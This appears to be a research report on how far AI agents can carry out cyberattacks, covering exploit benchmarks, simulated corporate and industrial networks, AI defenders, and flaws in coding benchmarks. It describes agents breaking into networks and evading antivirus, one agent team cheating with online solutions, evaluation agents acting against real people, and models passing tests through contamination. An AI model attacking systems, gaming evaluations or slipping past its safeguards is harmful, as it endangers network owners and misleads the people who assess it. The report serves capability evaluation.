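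| Model | Flags captured | Successes with the intended flaw | Successes with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, or 17% of the total, so this test was far from saturated in May 2026. It also showed much larger differences between models than easier tests do. Mythos Preview solved about ten times as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier.

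The official score understates what the agents achieved. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the intended flaw, and these don't count as successes. Often the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby and switched to it. More rarely, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and searched the program for another. Either result would be useful to a real attacker, and searching for a new flaw is closer to open-ended work than the assigned task was. Some of these flags may reflect memory, though, since Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know about flaws in old versions of the software.

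The main score also overstates what the agents could do against real systems, which normally have the defences switched on. When the researchers enabled these defences, only 29% of Mythos Preview's successes and 17.5% of GPT-5.5's still worked. Mythos Preview therefore had working exploits for 5% of the full set. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers didn't rerun the tasks that the agent had failed or solved by another route. The defences are automatic features of the software, so the test still doesn't include anyone who would notice the attack and respond.

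Like AISI's token cap, the time limit held back the strongest model most. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still achieving new successes well after two hours.

Giving up early lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for the older model. In the records, it frequently judged the flaw unexploitable and stopped. Sometimes that may have been correct, because the researchers don't have a proven solution for every task, so some may be impossible. A benchmark that counts only successes gives no credit for recognising that a flaw can't be exploited, which would save a real attacker time.

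Scores have risen quickly since May. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026). A Korean summary of the announcement, *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), gives 42.4% for a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer requests.

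If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, 48.5% is about 435 working exploits, nearly three times Mythos Preview's total. The size of the jump depends on whether OpenAI also kept the two-hour limit, left the defences off and excluded unintended flaws. But no model in the original study exceeded about 25%, even if every captured flag is counted.

A model's score can depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ExploitBench as measuring whether a model can develop end-to-end exploits from a given vulnerability, which is also a fair description of ExploitGym. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. The same model failed more than half of the tasks on ExploitGym, so its ExploitBench score alone doesn't show that it can exploit practically any known flaw.

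### What a high score establishes

A high CTF score shows that an agent can exploit a weakness in an isolated system without step-by-step direction, once it has been told that a weakness exists. This is a real attack skill that was scarce until recently, and agents that have it can no longer be considered harmless for lack of technical ability. The score does not show whether an agent can pick a worthwhile target, move through a network, avoid detection or recognize when it has found what it was looking for.

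AISI's tests of open-weight models give some idea of how well CTF scores predict performance on longer attacks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels, but on "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step range, it got only as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

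Both models did worse on the long attack than their CTF scores would suggest. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges and can't tell whether the models stalled because a step was too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long operation. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price might partly make up for its weaker performance, since an attacker can afford many more attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

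*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports a similar gap. The model solved 20 of 22 well-scoped challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59% on scenarios that require a full attack, including planning and recovery from failures. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it reliably. On a third set of tests, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite".

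GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three sets, and averaged more than twice Sol's 27% on the full-attack scenarios. Large gains on narrow tasks have therefore come with large gains on broader ones. Small differences on narrow tasks are a less reliable guide to broader performance. GPT-6 Cyber scored six points higher than Astra on ExploitGym, where the agent starts with a known flaw, but *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* reports that Astra solved more of Irregular's challenges on real systems.

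## Attacks on simulated networks

CTF exercises test attack skills one at a time, while cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine them. At the start of 2026, the best agents got about halfway through AISI's first range. By November, two models were breaking into a much harder range on every completed run. None of AISI's ranges has included people who respond to an attack. The few tests with active defenders suggest that defenders can change the result completely.

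### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

"The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network, and AISI measures how far it gets along a route of 32 steps. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the route begins with scouting and attacks on web applications, continues with stolen credentials and movement between machines, and ends with the agent copying data out of the network. The steps are not equal units of work, because the later ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

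"Cooling Tower" is a range for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, such as in factories and power stations. It also contains ordinary IT systems, which the attacker must get through first. Ghanem explained that such a range may need to imitate the control hardware so that evaluators can check whether the agent affected the equipment.

### Results on "The Last Ones"

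Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished the range. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview alongside GPT-5.5.

That summer, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, averaged 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. All the runs in the table had a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

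| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed is a poor guide to how often a model finishes the whole attack. Three models averaged 16, 17 and 22 steps. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the run, they would be expected to finish about 22%, 25% and 46% of runs. They finished 0%, 10% and 30%. With ten runs per model, no single gap means much, but all three models finished fewer runs than expected, as one would expect if the later steps are harder.

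The averages also combine complete and unfinished runs. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs averaged about 15, and Opus 4.6's ten averaged 16. Because the three models got about equally far on average in their unfinished runs, Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from the runs it completed.

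Which measure matters more depends on the attacker. A spy who wants a particular set of records gains nothing from an attack that stops at step 25. A criminal may already have passwords to sell by then, so counting only finished runs would understate the damage.

Ten runs are too few to tell apart models of similar ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by a gap at least as large as 6 to 3 about 18% of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first version could not.

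Kimi K3's single success matters because Moonshot has since released the model's weights, so other people can run it on their own computers. The agencies concluded that the model, like Mythos Preview, can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A 10% success rate matters little on an unmonitored network, where the attacker can keep trying, but on a monitored network each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

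### The effect of larger budgets

The 100-million-token budget is 40 times the cap on AISI's narrow cyber suite, but Mythos Preview was still making progress when it ran out. So its result of 3 out of 10 probably understates its ability. Money is not much of a constraint at this scale, since AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

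Extra tokens help less when an agent is stuck. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Its early speed would have been a poor predictor of how far it got.

Part of the benefit of a large token budget may also depend on the absence of defenders. On these ranges, an agent can fail repeatedly without consequence, whereas on a monitored network every additional attempt could expose it. But an agent can also use tokens to plan or to study files it has already copied, which alerts no one. AISI plots progress against total tokens, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from thinking and how much from trying again.

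### Getting stuck before the industrial systems

The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the range's IT sections. The failure therefore doesn't show how well the model can attack industrial systems, because a model that never reaches the control equipment isn't tested on it.

The same problem affects any test in which the steps come in a fixed order. Suppose 2 runs out of 10 get past the IT systems and both then succeed against the industrial ones. The overall success rate is 20%, although the agent succeeded every time it reached the part evaluators cared about. To measure the industrial skill separately, evaluators would have to start some runs at the industrial systems. Such runs would also be relevant to real attacks, since a person could break into the IT systems and then hand over to the agent.

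The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs, so it could get through both parts. But Cooling Tower simulates only one plant. Industrial equipment varies a great deal, so success against one set of controls is weak evidence of how the model would perform against another.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network uses many standard defensive practices and automated security controls.

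The designers of "The Last Ones" left a route for the attacker to find. They left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to look for a weakness without any guarantee that one existed. CTF exercises provide that guarantee, which is one of their main conveniences.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

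Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared that time with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9 objects that building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a human attacker would be.

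The models also succeeded in a way that AISI had not seen before on its ranges. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. An agent that works like this depends less on whether its training data included the right technique, so its results are more likely to carry over to unfamiliar networks.

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result therefore shows what they can do once inside, not whether they could have broken in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. But real companies also make configuration mistakes, and this one remained after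 specialists had spent five months trying to build a secure network.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users.

Other features made the test harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not look up documentation or download tools. AISI had tightened its internet controls after agents in a July evaluation acted against real people (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Zero Energy also has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has less to search but cannot get in by deceiving people.

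GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs. A model that solved it 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing so 12 times in a row, so Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%. But because all the runs were on the same network, they can't show what share of well-secured companies have a weakness that the model could find.

### A judgement from early 2026

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early in the year, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people. According to TechInformed, they reached this judgement because agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and could not recover from simple errors without help.

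This was a fair description of the range results at the time, since no model had finished "The Last Ones". In April, Mythos Preview showed that an agent could complete a long attack, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts, which is not reliable. Even the newer version's 6 out of 10 was consistent with the judgement. The Zero Energy results contradict it, because two models have now reliably completed a long attack on a simulated network with nobody responding.

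But reliability on one range does not guarantee reliability on others. GPT-6 Astra, which never failed a completed run on Zero Energy, averaged 59% on Irregular's full-attack scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes these scenarios as built around attack trees, which set out the conditions each step depends on. The company chose this format because models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence, follow a branching operation or fix their own errors.

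Irregular concludes that tests of individual tasks underestimate the operational risk, but the failures it describes suggest that they overestimate it. A model that passes every separate task but cannot combine them looks more dangerous in those tests than it would be in a real operation.

Bengio and colleagues also stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. Tests on simulated networks cannot confirm or refute this, because it is a claim about what attackers have done. Models may be able to carry out such attacks well before anyone uses them to do so or a victim recognises such an attack.

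### Adding defenders

Zero Energy has no security team, so it did not test whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access when somebody tried to remove them. Noisy behaviour on a range without defenders also does not show that an agent is incapable of stealth, since the agent has no reason to be quiet.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on defenders. It compares attacks on the same simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and in one set of experiments it had 60 minutes to capture flags on a network of 6 machines and another of 30. The defending agents could change passwords, block traffic, stop suspicious programs and isolate machines.

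| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker found another with the same weakness, but guarding every machine stopped the attack completely. The agent that controlled all the machines cost only $1.31 to $6.41 per session.

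The zeros exaggerate what defenders could do in a working company. On the 30-machine network, the defending agents won by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable, which would have shut out customers and employees as well as the attacker. The experiment did not penalise the defenders for this, just as AISI's ranges do not penalise attackers for noise. The defenders also typically secured the machines within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed more than 20 minutes to capture its first flag even without opposition. A real security team rarely knows that an attack is about to start, although it can fix weak passwords and old software at any time.

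The researchers then used two more realistic exercises from the company CYBER RANGES, in which the defender had full knowledge of the network and a 30-minute head start. In the military-intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when there was no defender and none when there was one. In the technology-company exercise, it took over 11 of 13 machines when there was no defender. A defender running Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack by a factor of three.

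A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster in the technology-company exercise but still lost 11 machines. It failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out of part of the network. An evaluation that only records whether an agent triggers an alarm would have missed these failures in the defender's response and counted the exercise as a success for the defence.

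Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise their results by saying that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%. That range leaves out the weaker defences, since an attacker facing one guarded machine still captured 60 to 70% of the flags. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics and others for CYBER RANGES, so they have a commercial interest in showing that ranges need AI defenders. The attacker was a model from February, which did far worse on AISI's ranges than later models. The study shows that active defence can make a very large difference, but how large it would be against an agent like GPT-6.2 Astra is unknown.

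The researchers also found that one team of agents had cheated on a commercial training network with 27 flags. The team captured 19 flags, but only 14 of them legitimately, because it had looked up published solutions online. Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but it can also inflate the score when the test network is public.

Detection tools also vary. AISI ran agents on a test copy of its own systems, with the same defences as the live version, and found that one basic commercial alerting tool flagged none of their activity. A range without monitoring may therefore be a reasonable model of a company that relies on a similar tool.

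### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider sample of networks than AISI's ranges. It has eight simulated company networks, each with 15 to 23 machines, about the size of "The Last Ones". Of the 156 internal machines across the eight networks, 113 are decoys that play no part in the intended attack. The agent receives only the address of an entry point and has to break into the first machine itself, whereas on "The Last Ones" it starts with access.

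GPT-5.5 did best of the six models tested, completing 31.7% of the tasks on these networks. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 15%, excluding 12 runs that it ended by refusing to continue. The score measures how many machines an agent took over, not how many entire networks. The best agents took over nearly every machine on some networks but got no further than the entry point on others.

Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.5 once failed to break into a machine with a standard tool, then succeeded in another run by writing its own. GPT-5.5's score rose to 43.9% when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

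The researchers repeated the test with hints to find out what was holding the agents back. A map of the network barely helped several of them. When the researchers also told the agents which weaknesses to exploit, GPT-5.5's score rose to 46.3%. Finding the weaknesses was therefore part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks.

In the failed runs, agents spent much of their effort on machines that had nothing to exploit, where an experienced attacker would have moved on. They also failed to make full use of the systems they had taken over. In one run, an agent took over the company's internal wiki but missed the route to the next system because it did not search the wiki properly for passwords. PentestGPT-V2, a specialised security agent, failed at the same point.

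A separate part of the benchmark uses 15 real web applications with 110 known flaws, some of them introduced by the researchers. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of these flaws when given only the application's address, and 33.0% when given the flaws' locations and types. Its success rate fell from 35% for flaws two interactions away from the starting page to 11% for flaws six interactions away. The score does not count flaws that agents found outside the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI.

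Some of the eight networks include defences. Antivirus software deletes suspicious files, honeypots (fake services meant to catch intruders) record visits, and in some networks a simulated defender reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. The agents coped well with the antivirus software, altering the malicious files it removed and quickly regaining access. They were much worse at staying unnoticed, and repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs.

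Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet reliable attackers. This is consistent with GPT-5.5 finishing "The Last Ones" in only 3 of 10 runs. But Liu and colleagues' benchmark allows 500 actions and two hours per network, and GPT-5.5 used 85 minutes on average. All 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took longer than two hours, so they would have counted as failures under that limit.

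## Software tests compared with maintainers' judgements

In CTF exercises and cyber ranges, an attack counts as successful when the agent captures a flag or takes over a machine. This doesn't show whether an experienced attacker would find the result good enough to use. Software engineering has better evidence on the gap between passing a test and producing usable work, because open-source maintainers judge other people's code every day. When researchers showed maintainers code that had passed automatic tests, the maintainers rejected much of it. It is less clear whether an attacker would have the same complaints.

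### How SWE-bench grades a change

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, such as a bug report, that a contributor resolved with a pull request (a proposed change to the project's code). The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the benchmark grades an agent's change with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees the tests and succeeds only if its change passes all of them.

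In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 that seemed clear and fair. This collection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding agents. Its tests check only how the code behaves, and they mostly cover only behaviour the original contributor thought to test.

### METR's first comparison

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared hidden tests with manual review on 18 real issues. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per issue, and 1.3 hours on average. METR gave the issues to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold.

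The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, including four that had passed, and checked them for five kinds of defect. They judged that none could be merged into the project as it stood.

| Defect | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
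| Major parts lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these defects. Changes that passed the tests were far more likely to work, but they had the other four defects about as often as changes that failed. However, only four changes passed, which is too few to establish this.

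The agent's work was still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the average task had taken a maintainer. It also noted that both projects are large and mature, with very high standards, and that agents may do better on projects with lower standards.

### Maintainers review 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

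Maintainers don't always agree, so a rejection may reflect the reviewer more than the code. To measure this, METR resubmitted 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human fixes would score 100%.

Suppose that an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 problems and that maintainers accept 24 of its changes. The unadjusted gap is 36 percentage points. If maintainers would accept only 68 of 100 human fixes, the agent's adjusted acceptance rate is 35% (24 ÷ 0.68) and the adjusted gap is 25 points. METR found similar average gaps of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. METR concluded that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

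The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the gap would disappear only if the acceptance rate for human fixes were as low as 39%.

The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage. Human contributors usually revise their work after feedback, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, because their projects had merged them. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and thinks better prompts and more elicitation could fix many of the problems.

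The gap varied widely by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so no single correction fits every SWE-bench score. It looks larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because the problems vary little in length.

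Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written. Others did not fix the issue, or broke something else. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. On many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes had failed the tests, those from the next model, Claude Opus 4, failed only on code quality.

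METR found weak evidence that the gap between models' test scores and their scores from maintainers was growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Tests that reject working code

Tests can also fail code that works. METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. OpenAI found many more faulty tests in February 2026, when it audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

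The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests required details the agent had no way of knowing. One problem requires a tool to read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for features that the description left out. In one of these, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one.

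The two findings are compatible. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, and the 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the full benchmark. METR's result of one in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. A change that fails an unfair test can also still be wrong.

If those 82 problems were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score on SWE-bench Verified would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to measure progress.

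### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that a model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

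To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

Contamination raises scores and unfair tests lower them, but the two also interact. If a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a model that remembers the original fix can pass while a more capable model without that memory fails. Differences in scores on such problems can therefore reflect memory rather than skill.

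Newer benchmarks try to screen out such tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs, rejects problems whose hidden tests require a helper function or the exact wording of an error message that the original author happened to write.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public problems, the leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the problems were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 problems. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken problems, and a review by engineers working in groups of five found 249.

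Faults such as overly strict tests and instructions that omit a requirement lower scores, while weak tests raise them by letting incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, some ways of running the benchmark also inflated scores by leaving the solution where an agent could find it.

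If 30% of the problems are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken problems, perhaps because their tests were weak or because it guessed or remembered what they required. But broken problems can't explain the whole rise in scores. Even if the best model passed all of them, it must also have solved sound problems worth at least 50 points, compared with at most 23 points eight months earlier. Most of this gain of at least 27 points is probably real, unless the models had also seen answers to many of the sound problems.

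OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The company uses coding evaluations in safety decisions, and it warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe.

### Has the gap narrowed?

METR's comparison covers models only up to September 2025. The closest substitute for newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these faults scores zero, and the rest receive a score for quality. Automatic tests and an AI model grade each change in place of the maintainers, so the scores only predict what maintainers would decide.

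Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in June. In July, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, reported 46.5% for the same model on version 1.1 of the benchmark. This 12-point rise shows how much the result depends on the details of the test, so only scores on the same version are worth comparing. The table below adds figures from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It also includes Terminal-Bench, a set of automatically checked command-line tasks, for contrast.

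| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | 38.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.9% | 46.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 50.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 54.6% | 45.5% |

The best score on version 1.1 rose by 8 points between July and October. Scores rose faster on the hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30% on the hardest subset, up from around 10% for the previous Opus model. Cognition's staff first suspected a bug, but the model also did better in their daily work. Anthropic sells the model, so it had reason to publicise this, but the other results also show improvement.

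The gap between the two kinds of score has shrunk more slowly, from about 40 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37 for GPT-6 Astra. Part of this gap comes from harder tasks and FrontierCode's deductions for quality, so it doesn't measure the same thing as METR's gap, which came from grading the same changes in two ways.

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria. The best models scored about 10 percentage points lower on it, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Grok 4.7 grew from 7 points to 17, so here too a harder test separated models that had scored similarly on an easier one.

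Agents score much lower when a task counts only if they finish all of it. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in a simulated company, where agents have to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

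### What happens in real projects

The difference between agents and people is smaller in real projects. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Davis, 2026) compared 1,130 pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, all meant to make software run faster and collected up to June 2026. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the human ones, so the agents' rate was about three-quarters of the human rate. METR's averages imply that it was about 58% of the human rate for changes that had passed the tests. The two results aren't directly comparable, because in real projects a person can choose which of an agent's changes to submit and ask the agent to revise them.

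Merge rates also depend on what maintainers think of AI. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Maintainers usually didn't explain the label, and the reasons they did give ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-generated. A maintainer who distrusts AI may reject good code, which would make the agents look worse than they are.

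But maintainers also accept code that doesn't work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. It found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, while nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a fix also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked.

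Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests written by agents and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written pull requests in the same projects. The agent that wrote the original pull request also wrote about 70% of these fixes. Agents can therefore repair much of their own work once a problem is found. They had no chance to do so in METR's study because they got only a single attempt.

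The evidence suggests that newer models write more code that maintainers would accept, but that passing the tests still doesn't guarantee acceptance. How much of METR's original gap remains is unknown, because none of the later studies had maintainers review test-passing changes without knowing who wrote them.

### Why the gap may matter less for attacks

Attackers don't need maintainers to accept their code. Four of METR's five kinds of defect concern tests, documentation, formatting and readability, which hardly matter in an exploit that someone runs only once. Only one of the four changes that passed the tests in METR's first study had a fault in its main function, so someone who cared only about whether the code worked might have accepted the other three.

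Lu and colleagues give an example of a fault that wouldn't matter to an attacker. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The program printed the same text either way, but the change broke a blocking rule because it could cause trouble if someone later altered the function.

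Attackers can also be less thorough in some parts of their work. On FrontierCode 2.0, an agent can fail if it fixes a bug in one place and misses the same bug elsewhere. An attacker who finds only one of those places can still get in. While auditing the benchmark, one of Cognition's agents found a security flaw in a project's own version of a fix. Finding such flaws helps attackers even if the agent can't write a fix that maintainers would merge.

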